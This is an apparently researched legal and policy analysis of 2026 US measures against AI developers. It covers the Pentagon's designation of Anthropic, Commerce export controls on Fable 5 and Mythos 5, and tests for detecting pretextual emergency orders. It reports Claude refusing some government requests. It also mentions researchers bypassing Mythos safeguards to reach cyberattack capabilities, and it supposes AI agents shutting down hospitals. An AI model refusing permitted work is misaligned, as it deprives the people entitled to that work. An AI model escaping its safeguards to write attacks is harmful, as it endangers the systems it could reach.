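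Another dispute is over a proposal to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that this would let AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange more information about citizens. He cites unnamed sources who expect it to mainly increase surveillance of critics. That prediction is hard to check. Companies also have good reasons to tell the government about attacks on their systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the designation, argues that AI has become part of nearly every other kind of infrastructure. Legislators could allow companies to share technical evidence of attacks and specific threats of violence, but bar them from sharing files on people's opinions.

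### Claims of foreign influence

In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China was encouraging opposition to American data centres. He pointed to non-profit groups funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) reports that Cotton accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources, but thought foreign adversaries could exploit those concerns. He also criticised Senator Sanders for holding a panel with Chinese scientists on the existential risk of AI.

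Secret foreign funding of a political campaign is a legitimate subject for investigation, since voters may want to know who is paying. But such funding doesn't make the campaign's arguments false, and we can infer little from it about people who joined because their electricity bills went up. Cotton's criticism of the panel is more troubling, because any agreement to limit dangerous AI would need discussions between American and Chinese experts.

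That September the Justice Department warned that people who further the goals of a foreign power through public activity, including demonstrations, might have to notify the government or face prosecution. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) connects the warning to opponents of AI. The warning doesn't mention any particular protests, so Klippenstein is inferring the connection from the timing. On 14 September President Trump had posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also called people who say AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

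The inference is plausible but unproven. In any case, the law is narrower than the warning suggests. The Foreign Agents Registration Act applies to people who do certain political or related work for a foreign principal, such as a government, at its request or under its direction or control. Somebody who opposes a data centre for her own reasons isn't an agent of China, even if China would be pleased to see the project fail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, some violations carry up to six months in prison, and deliberate failure to register carries up to five years.

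The warning is also hard to reconcile with the department's own policy. According to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), the attorney general told prosecutors in 2025 to bring criminal charges under this Act and a related statute only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. If prosecutors follow that instruction, ordinary protesters face little risk of conviction. But few protesters will know about the instruction, so the warning may still deter some from protesting.

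### Tests for a restriction on speech

Article 19 of the ICCPR lets states restrict expression to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. A restriction must be set out in law, serve one of these aims and be necessary to achieve it.

- **Legality:** a published law must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and must not leave officials free to decide as they like.
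- **Necessity:** the government must show a direct and immediate connection between the speech and a specific threat.
- **Proportionality:** the restriction must be the least intrusive one that would work, and its benefit must justify its cost to free expression.

China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it, so critics can judge its model rules by these tests, though no one can enforce the tests there.

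The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, explain how to apply the treaty's limits. They aren't binding, but lawyers and UN bodies often use them. Under the principles, the state must justify any limit it imposes. It may cite national security only to protect the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. Isolated threats to law and order are not enough. When a government derogates in an emergency, each measure must respond to an actual or imminent danger and "may not be imposed merely because of an apprehension of potential danger".

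The break-ins of 2026 would meet that last requirement, but a forecast about superintelligence would not. The principle is less strict than it may seem to someone who finds the forecast convincing, because it applies only to measures that suspend rights. A government can still make companies test their models without suspending anybody's freedom of speech.

American courts normally apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, as in *Kohls v. Bonta*, unless the speech belongs to one of a few unprotected categories, such as incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for encouraging a crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. An essay arguing that people should someday destroy data centres is therefore protected, but telling an angry crowd at the gate of one to set fire to it now probably isn't.

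Threats are also unprotected. Since 2023, prosecutors have had to show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Obvious exaggeration doesn't count as a threat, so most "burn it down" posts are protected.

### A ban on attack instructions and a ban on causing panic

Suppose a legislature is considering two measures after AI agents have shut down several hospitals.

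One rule would punish people for publishing code or step-by-step instructions for a working attack on a hospital, power or water system. It would apply only if they knew that the flaw being exploited was unrepaired and that publication was likely to lead to an attack. The restriction would end for each flaw when the manufacturer repaired it, or after 90 days. People could still warn the public, describe the flaw in general terms and share the details with those who could fix it. Another rule would ban "panic-inducing" claims about AI during a declared emergency.

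| Test | Attack instructions | "Panic-inducing" claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legality | Probably passes, because a specialist can check whether the instructions work | Fails, because nobody can know in advance what will frighten other people |
| Necessity | Passes if readers could not easily get the instructions elsewhere | Fails for most claims, because the government can't connect them to a specific harm |
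| Proportionality | Probably passes, given the exceptions and the end date | Fails, because it also bans accurate warnings |
| Siracusa Principles in an emergency | Passes while the flaw can be used in an attack | Fails, unless a particular claim creates an imminent danger |
| US constitutional law | Uncertain | Almost certainly unconstitutional |

The first measure is legally uncertain in the United States because instructions can explain how to commit a crime without encouraging anyone to do it, so they often fall outside the incitement test. Courts have still allowed some liability for them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A federal law on bomb-making instructions similarly requires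 that the publisher intend them to be used for a violent crime, or know that a particular recipient intends to use them for one.

A drafter could add the same requirement here. The ban would then be much more likely to survive in court, but it would no longer cover someone who posts a working attack for attention and doesn't care who uses it. If a single attack could kill hundreds of patients, a legislature might reasonably keep the broader wording and accept the risk of losing in court.

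The second measure fails mainly because true statements can cause panic. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new illness resembling SARS. He died of the illness, COVID-19, and the authorities later withdrew the reprimand. In March 2020 Hungary made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods or distorted facts that could obstruct its response to the pandemic. Hungarian police detained people over Facebook posts critical of the government, then released them without charge.

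A ban on spreading panic about AI could work the same way. Officials who consider warnings about AI a conspiracy could use it against researchers who report a dangerous model. A government seeking emergency powers could use it against people who call its warnings exaggerated, by arguing that they are spreading confusion about the danger.

The legislature does have a legitimate worry, because a false report that AI agents have emptied the accounts at a particular bank could start a run on it within hours. A narrower law would punish people who state as fact that an attack is happening, knowing that the statement is false and likely to cause immediate, serious harm. It would not punish forecasts, opinions or honest mistakes, including a senator's speech that calls AI a national emergency.

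The narrower law wouldn't stop a rumour that people sincerely believe. The bank and the government would have to answer it quickly with accurate information. Depositors are more likely to believe them if officials haven't spent the previous months threatening people who raised the alarm.

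## Judging whether the stated danger is the real reason

A judge can strike down a ban on "panic-inducing" claims without asking why the legislature passed it, because the wording alone is sufficient grounds. An order against a single company is harder to judge, because officials may cite a real danger when their actual reason is that the company criticised them or refused them something.

The US government took two measures in 2026 that raise this question, both against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. In June the Commerce Department restricted access to two of those models after officials heard of a jailbreak. Much of the Pentagon's reasoning has become public through a lawsuit, but Commerce has published no reasons for its decision.

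### Six tests and the evidence for them

Officials who use a pretext won't admit it, so other people have to infer it from what the officials did.

| Test | Evidence to look for | Why an honest measure might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the measure fit the danger? | Whom the order covers, compared with who could cause the harm | Officials acted quickly and drew the line too widely |
| Do officials treat similar cases alike? | Tests of rival products, and any orders or requests to their makers | Officials happened to hear about one case first |
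| Did officials disclose the evidence or let someone independent check it? | The written finding, its date, its author and any test results | Details would help an attacker |
| Did officials try milder measures? | Letters, minutes and drafts that discuss alternatives | There was no time |
| Did the measure follow a dispute? | A dated record of the dispute, the danger and the decision | The dispute brought the danger to light |
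| Do the conditions for lifting it concern the danger? | The terms of the order, and what officials asked for in negotiations | Nobody yet knows what repair would be enough |

The conditions for lifting an order are often the most revealing evidence, because they show what officials want from the company. A safety order is probably genuine if the developer can end it by repairing a flaw, but if the developer has to drop a lawsuit instead, the flaw was probably not officials' main concern.

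The timing of an emergency order is weaker evidence of a pretext than it looks, because large AI companies are nearly always in some dispute with the government. Suppose that 20 of every 100 orders are pretexts, and that 80% of the pretexts follow a public dispute, compared with 30% of the honest orders. Then 16 pretexts and 24 honest orders follow a dispute, so an order that follows one has a 40% chance of being a pretext. Suppose officials also ignored milder measures in three-quarters of those pretexts and a quarter of those honest orders. That leaves 12 pretexts and 6 honest orders, so an order with both features has a 67% chance of being a pretext.

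These numbers are invented, and the second step assumes that the two results are independent. In practice, an official might fail several tests for the same innocent reason, such as haste. Several bad results therefore justify more suspicion than one, but less than the multiplication suggests.

### When the danger is real and the motive is bad

Suppose a city closes a restaurant because its kitchen has rats. The owner has just criticised the mayor in a newspaper, and five other restaurants with rats stay open. The rats do endanger diners, but the mayor is probably also taking revenge. Reopening the kitchen would expose customers to the rats, so a better remedy would keep it closed until the rats are gone, apply the same rule to the other five and cancel any further punishment.

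American courts deal with such mixed motives through the First Amendment test for retaliation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two cases, sets out the steps. The person or company must show three things:

- it said or did something that the First Amendment protects
- the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing
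- the protected speech was a substantial motivating factor in that response

The government can still win if it shows that it would have taken the same action without any wish to retaliate, not just that it could have. The restaurant owner would lose if the city routinely closed every kitchen with rats, even if the closure pleased the mayor. But the owner would have a good case if five competitors with rats were still open.

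A different rule applies when an official gives a false explanation, whatever the real reason is. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since taking office in 2017, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

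In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had the legal power to add a citizenship question to the census and enough evidence to make the choice reasonable. Five justices still sent the decision back because his stated reason, enforcing the Voting Rights Act, seemed "contrived". Agencies have to give genuine reasons so that courts and the public can examine them. The administration then abandoned the question.

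The Court allows officials to have political motives, prefer an outcome in advance and keep some of their reasons to themselves. It objected in the census case because Ross's explanation differed greatly from the record of how he had decided. The rule helps only where a court can review the agency's reasoning, which Congress has largely prevented for export controls.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

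American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024 under a usage policy that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

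Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March.

The Pentagon argues that the armed forces can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations its software will perform. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Government lawyers added that a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention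 (CDC).

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of essential military software creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a serious argument, because an officer with seconds to decide can't ask the supplier for permission.

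Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI would do for surveillance. It said it had never objected to particular military operations and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company had already resolved the CDC's problem, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the operation the executive had asked about.

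Both sides accept that the Pentagon can buy its AI from another supplier, but they disagree about whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk and restrict the company's dealings with other organisations.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
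| What they might do | Sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
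| View of the retaliation claim | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms explains the designation |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that the law on adversaries covers secret sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. She found that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she cancelled the designation, made her earlier temporary injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay.

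The majority in Washington read the other law more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. This reading makes a supplier's motive irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

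Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision. The difference in statutory wording explains part of the result, but not why the judges drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the same dispute. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the D.C. Circuit's conclusion to a distinction between refusing contract terms and speaking about them.

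The distinction is sound in principle, since a government may stop buying from a company that rejects its terms. It is hard to apply here because Anthropic refused the terms and criticised them publicly in the same week. The scope of the two cases may also have mattered. Judge Lin was considering the president's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's ban on outside business, while the Washington case concerned exclusion from Pentagon work. A security reason is much easier to find for the Pentagon exclusion because it is narrower.

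The judges also differed in how far they trusted the Pentagon. In April the same Washington panel had refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every large language model is a black box, and in California the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than the others.

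Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had extended a law about "hostile foreign actors" to potentially "every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

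For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat this as an active requirement despite the ruling in California. The wider bans covering other agencies and unrelated private business are not in force.

### Applying the tests to the designation

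One test is whether the measures fit the stated danger. Excluding Claude from combat systems fits a fear that it might refuse an order, but the February announcements went much further. As written, they also stopped a housing agency from using Claude and a defence contractor from using it for unrelated civilian work. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on outside business. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Officials may have needed that time to change suppliers, but the requirement is odd if they expected sabotage.

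Comparing similar cases can help show whether the stated danger is the real reason. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised its objections, so the Pentagon had some reason to treat it differently. But other developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon could probably designate them too. The most useful comparison would be how the Pentagon treats a developer that has such restrictions but has stayed quiet about them, and no public case provides it.

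The finding rested on a four-page memo dated 2 March. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. He claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first.

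The government dropped its earlier claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude. In a filing quoted in Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*, Anthropic called this "a supply-chain risk designation in search of a justification". Changing a justification is stronger evidence of pretext than offering a weak one, because it suggests that officials chose the outcome first. Still, a supplier could in theory tamper with a future version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit relied on that possibility and on Claude's earlier refusals.

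Anthropic saw the memo only after it sued. If officials had shown it the memo beforehand, it could have corrected the technical mistake within days. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit majority considered the missing procedure harmless because it would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That is a poor reason to excuse the omission when he is alleged to have already made up his mind.

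The law on adversaries requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth said there were none, but the file contains no discussion of alternatives. One obvious alternative was to end the contract and accept Anthropic's help with the transition.

The timing casts doubt on the Pentagon's stated fear of sabotage. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the two restrictions were in force and had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute. Michael wrote his memo on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. An official who expects a company to commit sabotage doesn't usually try to sign a contract with it, so the email makes more sense if the Pentagon's real objection was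 to the contract terms.

In February, Anthropic could have avoided the designation by accepting "all lawful uses". On the D.C. Circuit's view, that condition addresses the danger, because the danger is Anthropic's restrictions on use. Judge Lin's view implies that it doesn't, because a saboteur could sign the contract and still tamper with the model.

The evidence of an improper motive is strong for the wider bans, which fail almost every test. It is more mixed for the exclusion from Pentagon systems. Officials had a legitimate worry about depending on Claude, but a quiet termination would have dealt with most of it.

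### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's alternative threat would have treated Anthropic as a company the country couldn't do without, which Judge Lin thought inconsistent with calling it a danger to national security. Officials who really feared hidden sabotage would have little reason to force the suspected saboteur to supply more software. A company can be both indispensable and unreliable, however, which partly answers the judge's objection. A government that depends on a single shipyard might reasonably force it to finish a warship while worrying about its management.

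The Pentagon didn't carry out the threat, so no court tested it. The rules for the Act's priority orders generally allow a supplier to reject an order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a customer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted an existing product and that contract terms can't override a national defence order.

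The threat is better evidence about motive than about danger. Forcing Anthropic to supply the Pentagon and excluding it as a supplier have opposite effects on the Pentagon's software, but both pressure Anthropic to accept the same terms.

### The letter of 12 June on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a related model with powerful cyber abilities, so Anthropic switched off both.

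*Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Mondaq, researchers had reportedly found a way to bypass the safeguards and access unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing working attacks on them.

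Commerce claimed two legal grounds:

- The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Export regulations allow the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are plausible for a model that can write cyberattacks, but neither fits the letter very well. Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

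A bill in Congress would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Mondaq takes this as a sign that the department lacks that power now. This is weak evidence, because legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

On 26 June Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model's use by some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

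Several facts support the government's stated reason. Amodei had just called Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat that frontier models pose to national security. The warning came from outside the administration, from Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers. Amazon also develops competing models, so it wasn't entirely disinterested, but a shutdown would cost it money. Officials began to relax the controls after two weeks and ended them after 18 days, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to cripple Anthropic.

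The administration was also working with Anthropic by then. White House officials had discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with Amodei in April, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. This makes revenge for the Pentagon dispute a less likely explanation, though different officials may have wanted different things.

The lack of published reasons counts against the government. The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that officials often have to withhold information about enforcement, but argues that such secrecy conflicts with the rule of law when a decision may deny millions of people access to AI. Commerce could have kept the jailbreak secret and still stated the type of danger, the date of the test and who had confirmed it.

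Anthropic said the finding was narrow and the risks were no different from those of models already on the market. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, but its claim is easy to test. Independent experts could try the same technique on Fable 5 and its competitors, then compare how much help each model gave an attacker. If Fable 5 gave much more help than the others, that would justify singling it out. If several models were equally vulnerable, Commerce would have to explain why it acted against only one.

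The letter's restrictions also match the stated danger poorly. An American criminal could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had found a way to separate American users from foreign ones. Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who might have helped with a repair, lost access. So did allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. As Hendrix notes, a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier had stated that no company should be able to cut the US government off from AI it depends on, yet the letter forced Anthropic to cut off America's allies in this way.

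Clumsiness explains all this at least as well as pretext does. Export law distinguishes people by nationality, so an official who uses it in a hurry will end up with a rule about foreigners whether or not foreigners are the problem.

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. The letter came two days after Amodei had called for mandatory testing, and three and a half months after the Pentagon dispute became a public fight. But it also came soon after Fable 5's release and a specific warning about it, which is when an official honestly worried about the danger would have acted.

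The exemption of 26 June is more informative because it restored access first to organisations that defend important systems, which fits a fear of cyberattacks. The terms of the final release deserve scrutiny too. Requiring a repaired safeguard or closer monitoring would address the stated danger, but asking Anthropic to give up its limits on military use would not.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

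OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the day of the exemption. It had shown their capabilities to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it released them first to a "small group of trusted partners" and told the government who those partners were. Mondaq quotes the announcement without naming the company, and reports that the developer called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks.

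The request is evidence that officials were worried about powerful cyber models in general, not only about Anthropic. By the evening of 26 June, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 were each available to a limited group that the government knew about.

Anthropic had to withdraw products that people were already using, whereas OpenAI delayed a launch. According to Ball, Anthropic had also turned down an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5, while OpenAI agreed to what officials asked. These differences could justify an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI, but they are also what one would expect if officials were rewarding cooperation.

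OpenAI's arrangement was gentler but is harder to review. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 had no government order to challenge, no published finding to read and no fixed end date. OpenAI agreed two weeks after the government forced a competitor to switch off its leading products, and it may well have had that in mind. Such informal pressure can be a sensible first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. Officials should still put the request in writing, with a reason and an end date, so that others can later apply the same tests to it.

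### Results of the tests

The table separates what the public evidence supports from what it can't show.

| Test | Supply-chain designation | Defense Production Act threat | Letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with the danger | Arguable for Pentagon systems, poor for the wider bans | Arguable for securing supply, poor for preventing sabotage | Partial: it limited access to cyber tools but also shut out allies and Anthropic's staff | Fairly good |
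| Similar cases | Unknown: whether the Pentagon would designate a quieter company with similar restrictions | Unknown: whether another supplier that refused would face the same threat | Unknown: whether rival models had the same weakness | Similar to Mythos 5 after 26 June, but by request |
| Evidence | Public after a lawsuit; the government abandoned its main technical claim | Unknown: whether officials prepared a legal or factual case | Unknown: how serious the jailbreak was | Unknown: what the preview showed |
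| Milder measures | No alternatives discussed in the file | Months of negotiation came first | Officials reportedly asked for a withdrawal first. Unknown: whether they considered a repair without a shutdown | A request was itself a mild measure |
| Timing | The day after Amodei's public refusal | During a public dispute over the contract | After both a dispute and an outside warning. Unknown: how much each mattered | Unknown: whether the action against Anthropic influenced OpenAI |
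| Conditions for lifting | Contract terms, which concern the danger only on the Pentagon's view | The same contract terms | The 26 June exemption for trusted partners fits the danger | Unknown: what would have ended the restriction if OpenAI had objected |

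## Reviewing a measure in force and ending it

Without Anthropic's lawsuits, the public would know much less about why the Pentagon penalised the company. Anyone reviewing an emergency measure needs to know who can demand the documents behind it and who can make officials stop enforcing it.

| Reviewer | What they can see | What they can order | How officials avoid them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
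| Courts | Documents in the case, including secret ones the government submits | Suspending or cancelling the measure | Withdrawing the measure before a ruling, or reissuing it under another law |
| Legislatures | Whatever a committee gets by request, subpoena or closed briefing | Changing the law or cutting funds | Delay, claims of privilege, briefing only a few members |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all the records of their own department | Nothing; they report and recommend | The president dismisses them or leaves the post empty |
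| Independent technical bodies | The model and the tests, if the developer and the agency agree | Usually nothing | Not asking them, or classifying the test |
| Whistleblowers | What they come across at work | Nothing | Retaliation and secrecy agreements |
| The press | What sources and public records provide | Nothing | Withholding records and hunting for sources |

Only courts and legislatures can end a measure that officials want to keep. They often depend on the others for the facts.

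### Cases that stopped a president and cases that deferred

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had decided against giving presidents such a power. Justice Robert Jackson added a test that judges still use. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

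The Court used similar reasoning about tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had relied on IEEPA to tax imports from most of the world, citing emergencies over drugs and trade deficits. Six of the nine justices held that a power to "regulate" imports doesn't include a power to tax them. Importers had paid well over $100 billion by the time of the ruling, about a year after the first of these tariffs. The same day, the president announced new tariffs under a different statute, which limited them to 150 days.

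In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), by contrast, the Court upheld an order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Six justices accepted the army's claim that it couldn't quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones. Government lawyers knew that other agencies had contradicted parts of the army's evidence but didn't make this clear to the Court. A judge overturned Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983, after researchers found documents showing what the lawyers had known.

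*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) concerned restrictions on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. The challengers pointed to the president's statements about Muslims as evidence of his real motive. Five justices considered the statements but upheld the policy, asking only whether it had a plausible connection to national security. They also called *Korematsu* gravely wrong.

In the two cases that presidents lost, the dispute was about what Congress had authorised, so the justices didn't have to decide whether the danger was real. In the other two, the challengers asked them to disbelieve the government about a danger or a motive. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a company has a better chance of showing that a statute doesn't cover AI models than of showing that officials exaggerated a threat. Anthropic's win in San Francisco, where the judge found a bad motive, is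 an exception. *Hawaii* also involved the admission of foreigners, a subject on which courts give presidents unusual freedom. Officials might therefore hope for gentler review if they describe an AI shutdown as a restriction on foreign users.

### Secret evidence

A judge can read the government's classified evidence without showing it to the company or its lawyers, as IEEPA expressly allows. The company may get an unclassified summary, but it can't correct mistakes in a document it hasn't seen.

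The government can also claim the state secrets privilege, which removes evidence from a case altogether. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The air force refused, saying the report would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without looking at it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained no details of the equipment.

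Judges have some ways to limit the harm when the government uses classified evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its American wind farms. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok without relying on the classified evidence the government had filed.

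A judge who reads the results of a secret test of an AI model can't tell whether the test was any good, so the court should be able to appoint an expert with a security clearance to repeat it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, has been able to get outside technical advice since 2015.

### Why export controls are hard to challenge

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to give its reasons. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Commerce Department's export work from those provisions.

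A company can still claim that an export control violates the Constitution, or that officials plainly exceeded the statute. The second claim rarely works, and in 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the claim after Commerce restricted it over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because the company had not shown an obvious and extreme legal error.

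Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued over the Commerce Department's controls on 23 June 2026. One of its better arguments is that when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) takes this point from a Harvard Law Review analysis. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit, and the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court limited that argument in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). The FBI had taken a man off the No Fly List after he sued, and the justices unanimously let his case continue because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on it.

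There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because nobody can recall a weapon part once it has left the country, and the evidence often comes from spies. The case is weaker for an AI service that the developer can switch off in minutes. Congress could let officials suspend such a service at once but restore ordinary court review after, say, 14 days.

### Informal pressure

Someone who objects to an informal request, such as the one behind OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, has to prove that officials made a threat and that the threat caused the harm.

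In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused New York's financial regulator of offering to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. All nine justices held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use threats of legal action to suppress its speech. But an appeals court later ruled that the regulator didn't have to pay damages, because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

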